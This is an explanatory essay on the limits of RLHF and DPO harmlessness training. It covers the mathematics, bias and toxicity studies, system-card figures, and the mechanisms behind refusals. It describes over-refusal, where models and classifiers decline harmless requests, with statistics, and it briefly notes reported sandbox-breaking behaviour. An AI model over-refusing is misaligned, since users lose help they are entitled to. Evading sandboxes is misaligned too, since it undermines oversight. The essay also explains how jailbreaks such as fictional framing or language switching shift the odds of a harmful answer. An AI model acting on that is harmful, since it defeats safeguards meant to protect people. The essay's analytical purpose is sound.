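# The limits of RLHF and DPO harmlessness training against jailbreaks and skilled misuse

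## How RLHF and DPO train a model to be harmless

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use them to make chatbots helpful and also harmless, which means teaching a model to decline dangerous requests and to keep abusive or prejudiced language out of its answers. Harmlessness training did much to make chatbots fit for the public, yet people who set out to defeat it keep succeeding. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, reports that users got past GPT-4's restrictions within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. A good part of the reason is what the training optimises.

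### From web text to an assistant

To build a chatbot, the developer first pretrains a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network learns whatever helps with prediction, including grammar and history but also slurs, scams and laboratory chemistry. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) stress in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a dangerous question, a pretrained model may continue with an answer, more questions or the kind of abuse found in forum threads, depending on what usually follows such text.

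The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write sample answers to a range of prompts and the network learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. Good sample answers take time and skill to write, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, notes that comparisons between answers are often easier to collect. Preference training uses these comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, someone picks the best one, and training shifts the model towards answers like it. The model as it stood before preference training is called the reference model, and it is central to the mathematics below.

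A refusal is an answer that declines a request because it looks harmful. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give what its safeguards should withhold. Clifford mentions two old types, switching to another language and wrapping the request in a fictional scene. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse, including harmlessness training, classifiers (separate models that check inputs or outputs and block the dangerous ones), account monitoring and limits on access. A product can therefore block an attack that would work on the model alone.

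Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered under a given attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which the tester takes a list of harmful requests, transforms each one with the attack, sends the results to the target system and passes the responses to the judge, which may be a person, another language model or a crude keyword search. Each part of the test can change the measured rate. They argue that if one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the figures alone do not show that the first is better, because the testers may have counted success differently or allowed a different number of attempts.

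### RLHF: from paired answers to a reward

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest early account of RLHF for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two possible answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In a separate harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* answer. The other answer was then treated as the preferred one in training.

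The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches were mostly about helpfulness. One had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 for harmlessness, and another had 22,000 for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. Anthropic gave the workers no fixed definition of harm and let them use their own intuitions. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. "Harmless" here therefore means roughly whichever response a modest number of paid workers disliked less, in conversations they had started themselves.

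Asking for the worse answer also had the side effect of making conversations worse as they went on, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues suspected that a flat "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good harmlessness score. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to give that reply, and they expected this to be easier to learn than being helpful.

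RLHF trains a model towards whatever responses labellers prefer, and these need not be harmless. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a user's request was potentially harmful, and asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

To turn comparisons into something a model can optimise, the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

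$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, raters are predicted to choose each one 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 1, raters are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 4, 98% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The developer trains the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

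Reinforcement learning then trains the language model against these scores. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and answers $y$ that the model writes. The right-hand term is a penalty for differing from the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. A larger coefficient $\beta$ strengthens the penalty, which keeps the model closer to the reference model but leaves less room to increase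 the reward. Developers have often used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this training, which repeatedly has the model write answers, scores them and makes answers like the high-scoring ones a little more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one text has the highest reward, a model trained only to maximise reward would ideally write nothing but that text, even if the reward model were flawless.

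*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's variant of RLHF, which replaces human harm labels with AI feedback based on about ten principles written in plain English. First, a model trained only for helpfulness answers provocative prompts, usually harmfully. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it, several times over, and they fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites. Next, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle. Those choices train the reward model on harmlessness, while human choices still train it on helpfulness.

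The Anthropic team made this change partly because crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive answers, and the team wanted a model that explained its objections. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human harm labels. However, the change matters less for jailbreaks than it might seem to. The labels come from a different source, but the last step is still reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the analysis of the RLHF objective still applies.

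### Why the harmful answer never quite disappears

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and most of what follows in the argument about jailbreaks rests on it. Take a single prompt $x$ and write the objective as one average over the model's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a candidate solution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

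$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and putting the result back into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, optimizing the objective means minimizing the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof in this form. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior over text, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior.

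The ideal outcome of RLHF is thus a reweighting of the answers that the reference model could already give. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward. If the old probability is above zero and the reward is finite, the new probability is also above zero. A harmful answer with a very low reward therefore becomes rare but not impossible.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that for some dangerous request the reference model complies nine times for every time it refuses. Suppose all compliant answers have one reward, all refusals have another, and the refusals score 4 points higher, so that the reward model expects 98% of raters to side with the refusal. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. In the ratio of the two probabilities $Z(x)$ drops out, and the new odds of a harmful answer against a refusal are

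$$9\times e^{-4/0.5}=9\times e^{-8}\approx 0.003$$

Training has reduced the probability of the harmful answer from 90% to about 0.3%. A user who asks once is therefore very unlikely to get it, but one who keeps asking the same question probably will eventually. If the model draws each answer at random, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 26% over 100 attempts and about 95% over 1,000. The result is also sensitive to the reward gap. With a gap of 2 instead of 4, the probability of the harmful answer on each attempt would be 14%, and with a gap of 8 it would be about one in a million.

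Korbak and colleagues discuss a hard prohibition, in which a system must never produce a curse word. One can define the target distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each text by 1 if the text is clean and by 0 if it is not. This gives the banned texts a probability of exactly zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the clean texts unchanged. In the RLHF formula, only a reward of minus infinity for the banned texts would achieve the same. Reward models return finite scores, and human preferences come in degrees, so RLHF has no natural way to express an absolute prohibition.

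The formula describes real training runs only loosely. In the helpful-and-harmless experiments, Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to just 0.001 and remarked that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With that coefficient, the ideal solution for a 4-point gap would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{-4000}$, which is effectively zero. Their models never came near that ideal, but the penalty can hardly have kept the models from reaching it, because the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, where the penalty is worth at most a tenth of a reward point. The models stayed near their starting point because training was finite. The 0.3% in the example therefore illustrates the objective and is not an estimate for any product.

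The qualitative conclusion is better supported than the number. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every finite text keeps some probability after any training. Operators can discard very unlikely tokens when they generate text, which removes some rare answers. Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence over much of training. They took this as a sign that most of RLHF happens close to the initial model, and asked whether it teaches new skills or only concentrates the model on a subset of its existing behaviours.

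### DPO: the same solution without a reward model

RLHF is laborious. It needs a separate reward model, and the language model must keep generating fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution makes both unnecessary. Read forwards, it converts a reward into a model. Read backwards, it converts a model into a reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

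The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a fixed list of preferred and rejected answers. For an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, write $s(y)$ for the log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's log-probability:

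$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the reference model.
- $D$ is the list of comparisons. In harmlessness data, $x$ is typically a dangerous request, $y_w$ a refusal and $y_l$ a compliant answer.
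- $s(y_w)$ is positive if training has made the refusal more likely than it was under the reference model. $s(y_l)$ is negative if training has made the compliant answer less likely.
- The difference $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ is the log-ratio margin. It starts at zero and grows as the model learns the preference.
- $\beta$ scales the margin before it enters the logistic function $\sigma$.

This $\beta$ is the same coefficient that weights the KL penalty in RLHF. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that DPO's $\beta$ comes from the exact solution. The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty term, and the reference model enters only through the two log-ratios.

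In principle, then, DPO aims at the same solution as RLHF and shares its inability to rule an answer out. The way in which it approaches that solution adds something of its own. Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of parameters lowers it fastest. For each pair, the gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of

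$$\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})$$

This weight is the probability of the wrong ordering under the model's implied rewards. Consider a pair made up of a refusal and a compliant answer, with $\beta$ at 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so the margin is 0 and the weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$. At a margin of 20, the weight is $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$, about a quarter of its starting value, and at a margin of 50 it is below 0.01. DPO therefore trains the model mostly on pairs that it still gets wrong. This is deliberate, because the model could degenerate when the researchers removed the weighting.

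A margin of 20 means that the odds of this refusal against this compliant answer have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In long texts, that change is spread over many tokens. If the whole margin came from a compliant answer of 200 tokens, each token would need to lose only about 10% of its probability on average. The loss contains no term for a differently worded answer with the same dangerous content, so whether that answer also becomes less likely depends on how the network generalises.

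The "never impossible" result assumes finite rewards, an assumption that harmlessness data in particular can break. If every rater always prefers the refusal, no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the argument for a rival method, identity preference optimization (IPO), that DPO overfits the comparisons and neglects the KL term when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same tendency and IPO's remedy, a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin and penalises any overshoot. So in the limit of endless training, DPO could in theory drive a rejected answer's probability to zero.

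That limit gives little assurance of harmlessness, because real training stops before reaching it and slows well before then as the weight shrinks. More importantly, the unlimited push applies only to the rejected answers in the preference data, and the probability they lose must move to other answers. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

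*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports an experiment that used DPO to train two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse harmful prompts. Their refusal rates on the training prompts fell instead, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. For over 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so training lowered the probability of text very similar to what it was supposed to encourage, and compliant answers that were not in the pairs became more likely. Similarly, when a model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Pairs this similar are a data flaw that careful developers can avoid, and the result doesn't show that DPO usually weakens refusals, but it does show that the loss can fall without the model becoming safer.

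### What the guarantee covers

Both calculations, the 0.3% and the fading weight, concern prompts like those in the training set. The expectations in the RLHF objective and the DPO loss are both taken over $x\sim D$, so neither formula has a term for prompts missing from the training set. The KL penalty limits how far the model's answers may drift on the training prompts, but not on any others.

Reward models are also reliable only within limits. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the models' scores predicted human choices well, but trusted them only "on-distribution with the training set". When the researchers wrote a passage about American presidential elections that contained subtle mistakes, the reward models scored it much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers concluded that the models were not robust to adversaries. In another experiment, they split the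 comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and checked it with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. High scores can therefore become less meaningful during training even without unusual prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO models behave outside their training distribution. In their one test of this, they gave news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. That is mildly encouraging about a change of topic, but the test didn't include inputs designed to defeat the model.

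The worked example suggests how much a jailbreak can raise the odds of a harmful answer. Suppose an attacker finds a wording unlike anything in the training data, and the model responds to it as though the reward gap were 1 instead of 4, perhaps because the wording makes the training for helpfulness conflict with the training for harmlessness. With the same starting odds and the same $\beta$, the odds of a harmful answer become $9\times e^{-2}\approx 1.2$, so the model complies more often than it refuses, even though its parameters have not changed.

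## What the training achieves for ordinary users: toxicity, bias and over-refusal

Most people who use a chatbot never try to defeat its safeguards. Their requests resemble the prompts developers trained it on, so preference training should help them most, and for some kinds of harm it does. Chatbots now rarely answer an ordinary question with abuse or a crude stereotype, but developers have had much less success with prejudice that shows only in how a model judges people.

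GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to continue text, had no preference training, and showed clear religious bias. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave it the opening of a joke in which two Muslims walk into an unnamed place, and collected 100 continuations. Sixty-six were violent, compared with roughly 15% when the joke was about Christians. The weapons and settings varied widely, so the model was not just reproducing a few memorised headlines. When asked for analogies, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of trials and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%.

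The researchers counted violent continuations crudely, including any that contained a word from a list. One listed word was "shot", which could also mean a drink in a joke about a bar. But they used the same list for every religion, so false matches can hardly explain a gap of about 50 points.

They also tried putting a compliment to Muslims in front of the joke, which required no training. Averaged over 50 different adjectives, this cut the violent share from 66% to 46%, and the best six adjectives cut it to 20%. "Calm" had no significant effect. "Hard-working" and "luxurious" did better, apparently because they moved the story towards another subject. Users could avoid the stereotype this way only if they already knew about it.

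### Abusive language

Ouyang and colleagues compared their InstructGPT models with GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce insults, threats or obscenity. A classifier scored the continuations, and human labellers rated the outputs of three 175-billion-parameter models on 1,729 of the prompts. The researchers chose a higher proportion of the most toxic openings than the standard test uses, which inflates the absolute rates but still allows a comparison between models.

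How toxic InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3 depended on the instructions. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, human raters found the two about equally toxic. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. That makes sense, given that OpenAI's labellers had put helpfulness first during training and the model had become better at following instructions.

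Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless experiments, which Bai and colleagues also published in 2022, used a large set of comparisons about harm, which InstructGPT lacked. The trained models produced less toxic text and wrote more warmly about every racial and religious group in the test. The warmer tone benefits users, but differences between the groups remained, so the training did not achieve equal treatment.

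Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked at what happens when people provoke a model on purpose. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published the same year, crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to draw harmful answers from models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size the researchers tested four versions:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
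- a model with rejection sampling, which writes 16 answers and shows only those that a preference model scores as least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

In these tests, the plain models and those prompted with a written instruction were about as easy to provoke at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion, while the RLHF models became harder to provoke as they grew. Rejection sampling produced the most resistant models at every size, though they often resisted by being evasive.

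The crowdworkers mostly improvised in conversation, without the techniques that specialists have since developed. Their attempts resemble what an irritated or mischievous member of the public might type, so the result fits the common claim that such training prevents accidental harm better than intentional harm.

### Stereotypes in what a model writes

A sentence can be perfectly polite and still take for granted that the nurse is a woman. Toxicity scores miss this, and so Ouyang and colleagues ran separate bias tests on pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. Suppose a model gives the first sentence a share $p$ of the pair's total probability and the second sentence the rest. The test computes the entropy of that split:

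$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model with no preference has $p=0.5$ and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model that puts 90% on one of the sentences scores about 0.47 bits. Lower entropy counts as more bias. On this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. Instructing it to be respectful, which had reduced its toxicity, increased its measured bias.

However, the measure is blunt, because a model that puts 90% on the stereotyped sentence gets the same score as one that puts 90% on its opposite. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and suggested that the instructed model was more certain of its outputs, stereotyped or not. Preference training concentrates probability on favoured answers, so it might reduce entropy somewhat regardless of any change in prejudice. The test gives no evidence that bias decreased and only weak evidence that it increased.

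The joke about two Muslims is a more telling test because later researchers repeated it on models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to avoid such output. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) measured how much of the association remained in the Instruct series of GPT-3. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) reported two preregistered replications in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*. On the original test, InstructGPT produced few violent continuations and showed only a weak bias against Muslims.

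The bias returned when the researchers replaced the names of the religions with common first names associated with them. The rate of violent continuations rose several-fold and was again worse for Muslims. The model no longer responded to the word "Muslim" as it used to, but first names still triggered much of the association, which shows that training on a word may not carry over to other words that imply it.

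Hemmatian and colleagues then tested ChatGPT and found a bias many times stronger than InstructGPT's, for both religious labels and names. They took this as a sign that continued development had weakened the earlier debiasing. That is possible, but ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT in several ways, and the comparison can't show which of them was responsible. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a reduction in bias in one model may not carry over to its successor.

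### Bias in decisions

A name's effect on a model's output matters more when the model sorts job applications than when it finishes jokes. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied consequential judgements about people in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which *Nature* published later that year under another title. They borrowed the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear what they believe are different speakers and judge them by their speech alone.

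The researchers took short texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, some of them pairs with the same meaning. They put each text into a prompt that asked what the writer was like, and measured the probability that the models assigned to various adjectives. None of these prompts mentioned race, so any consistent difference between the two sets was a response to dialect. For comparison, they also measured overt stereotypes by asking the models about Black people explicitly.

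When asked openly about African Americans, the newer models chose largely favourable adjectives. But when they judged speakers of African American English by their dialect, they chose adjectives that agreed best with the stereotypes white Americans had reported in surveys from before the civil rights movement. The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of the African American English speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the hypothetical crime was murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the others.

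No court decides cases this way, and forcing a model to choose without real evidence exaggerates any bias it has. The bias is still worth knowing about because it appeared without any mention of race.

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on it. Overt stereotypes about Black people became much more favourable, but covert ones showed no clear improvement. Larger models showed the same pattern. The researchers worried that the training conceals a model's prejudice without removing it, and that people would mistake this for fairness. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their feedback training, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that this training caused the change. Whatever the cause, people could still be misled, because anyone who checked GPT-3.5 by asking for its opinion of Black people would have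 got a reassuring answer.

The mathematics of preference training offers a reason to expect this. Both answers in a preference pair respond to *one* prompt $x$. Discrimination is a difference between how a model treats two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in something irrelevant, such as dialect:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\neq\pi(y\mid x')$$

Raters look for problems within a single answer, where insults and open stereotypes are visible. They have no reason to object to a suggestion that an applicant would make a good cleaner, because the unfairness appears only in comparison with what the model suggests for an otherwise identical applicant. The standard training objective never includes that comparison.

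In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English, which the models also tended to favour. A language model trained with a biased reward model learns to optimise for that bias, so feedback training may sometimes worsen the bias that developers hope it will reduce.

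*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to German. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and this bias carried over into its decisions. Explicitly labelling someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than the dialect itself, so models do not always behave better when the group is named. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained hard on the labels that cause public scandal in the United States, which do not include labels for German dialect speakers.

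### What developers report today

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Scores on blunt harmful requests, made without a jailbreak, have been high for some time. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that 98.76% of the model's responses to single requests that violate Anthropic's policy were harmless, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% later in 2025. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, gives a figure of 97.84%, which means that Anthropic's own graders did not rate the response harmless for about one in 46 of these requests.

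The newest models have not improved steadily on this. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, also reports somewhat more undesirable answers than from recent Claude models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's review of the November card for their successors, notes further declines on some measures. He wasn't alarmed, because most rates remained very high and he suspected that the model was often right where the grading rubric marked it wrong.

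OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses harder tests because models scored so well on the older ones that the results no longer distinguished them well. The new tests use conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them ideally. The score is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across its safety evaluations, apart from a statistically insignificant drop on hateful content in a test with images. It also warns that error rates on these deliberately hard cases do not represent average traffic.

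Scores on bias tests look close to perfect. Developers often use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks a question about them. In the ambiguous half of the test, the description gives no basis for an answer, so the correct choice is that there is not enough information. Mythos Preview got 100% of these questions right, with a bias score of 0.01% (*Section 8*).

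A perfect BBQ score is good evidence that a model will not jump to an overt stereotype, but little evidence of how it judges people who write in a stigmatised dialect. BBQ mostly identifies people by a group label or a name that suggests the group, offers "not enough information" as an answer and rewards the model for choosing it. A model ranking job applicants doesn't have that option. Hofmann's results came from the situation BBQ avoids, where nobody mentions a group and the model has to choose.

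The harmlessness scores are limited because each company writes the policy, picks the requests and runs the grader. Anthropic's single-request tests for Opus 4.1 were in English only. Graders also change, which sometimes affects scores more than any change in the model. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview scored 94% against 64% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and *Section 8* attributes the jump to updated graders. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores across its system cards.

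Some tests probably make the product look worse than it is. OpenAI tested Astra without the product's surrounding safeguards, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved more safely with the standing instructions it has on claude.ai than through the developer interface without them. The risk of an openly abusive or dangerous answer is therefore low for someone using the ordinary app. These scores provide almost no evidence about how fairly the same model would rank job applications.

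### Over-refusal

A model that refused everything would score as perfectly harmless on most of these measures. Over-refusal is a milder form of that failure, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Ordinary users bear nearly all of the burden, because people with bad intentions have a reason to keep trying after a refusal.

Bai and colleagues found early on that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answer people found less harmful, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did just as badly on helpfulness. The two kinds of data reward opposite behaviour, because the winning answer is often a refusal in harmlessness comparisons and almost never one in helpfulness comparisons. A model has to learn to tell from the prompt whether to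 refuse, and the easy clues are surface features such as the word "kill". If the training data holds many dangerous questions with that word and few innocent ones, refusing whenever it appears is a simple way to lower the loss. Developers can correct this by adding comparisons in which a harmless prompt sounds dangerous and the helpful answer wins.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, measures how far a model relies on such clues. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer. Others use figures of speech, or ask about historical events or the privacy of fictional characters. Another 200 similarly worded prompts are unsafe, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. The researchers sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal.

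With Meta's original, cautious system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%, which shows that much of a model's over-refusal can come from instructions added after training. GPT-4 fully refused about 6%. The test prompts were chosen because they were likely to trigger refusals, so users would have met refusals far less often in daily use.

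Current rates on developers' own tests are much lower. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even small rates can matter because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests on sensitive topics were harmful, a model with a false refusal rate of 0.23% would refuse about 228 of the 99,000 harmless ones. At 5%, it would refuse 4,950, or about five for every harmful request.

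Refusal rates on particular subjects can also differ from the average. *Section 8* reports that Mythos Preview refused 13.5% of the time on political questions, compared with 4.0% for Opus 4.6. The refusals were spread evenly across ideological perspectives, so they did not make the model partisan, but they made it less useful for discussing politics.

The trade-off is clearest in security work, because defenders and intruders often ask for the same thing. In tests of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious ones least often. Either change could be right for a given product, but both largely reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

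Better training can make a model safer and reduce over-refusal at the same time. OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgemental caveats, which it calls a Pareto improvement. OpenAI scores these models on safe completion, which gives credit for any answer within policy, not only for a refusal. The claim rests on the company's own prompts and graders, but it is plausible. Llama 2 refused innocent questions because it misunderstood them, and a model that understands requests better can improve on both counts.

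For some users, the refusals that matter now come from classifiers rather than the trained model. Classifiers around Claude Fable block high-risk security tasks and most biology research, and a less capable Claude model answers instead. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign requests in exchange for a wider safety margin. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. A biologist with a legitimate question can therefore be blocked even when the model's own over-refusal rate is close to zero.

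## What the training changes inside the model, and what it leaves in place

A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack knowledge of the chemistry, or it may have that knowledge and a strong tendency to refuse. Both models would get the same score on a safety test, but only the second could provide dangerous information if someone got past the refusal. The mathematics of RLHF points to the second explanation, because ideal training only changes the probabilities of answers the reference model could already produce. Real training may not match that ideal, so researchers have looked inside trained models, switched parts of them on and off, and compared versions with and without refusals. Most of their findings support the view that training suppresses dangerous knowledge rather than removing it, though researchers disagree about how the suppression works.

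### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

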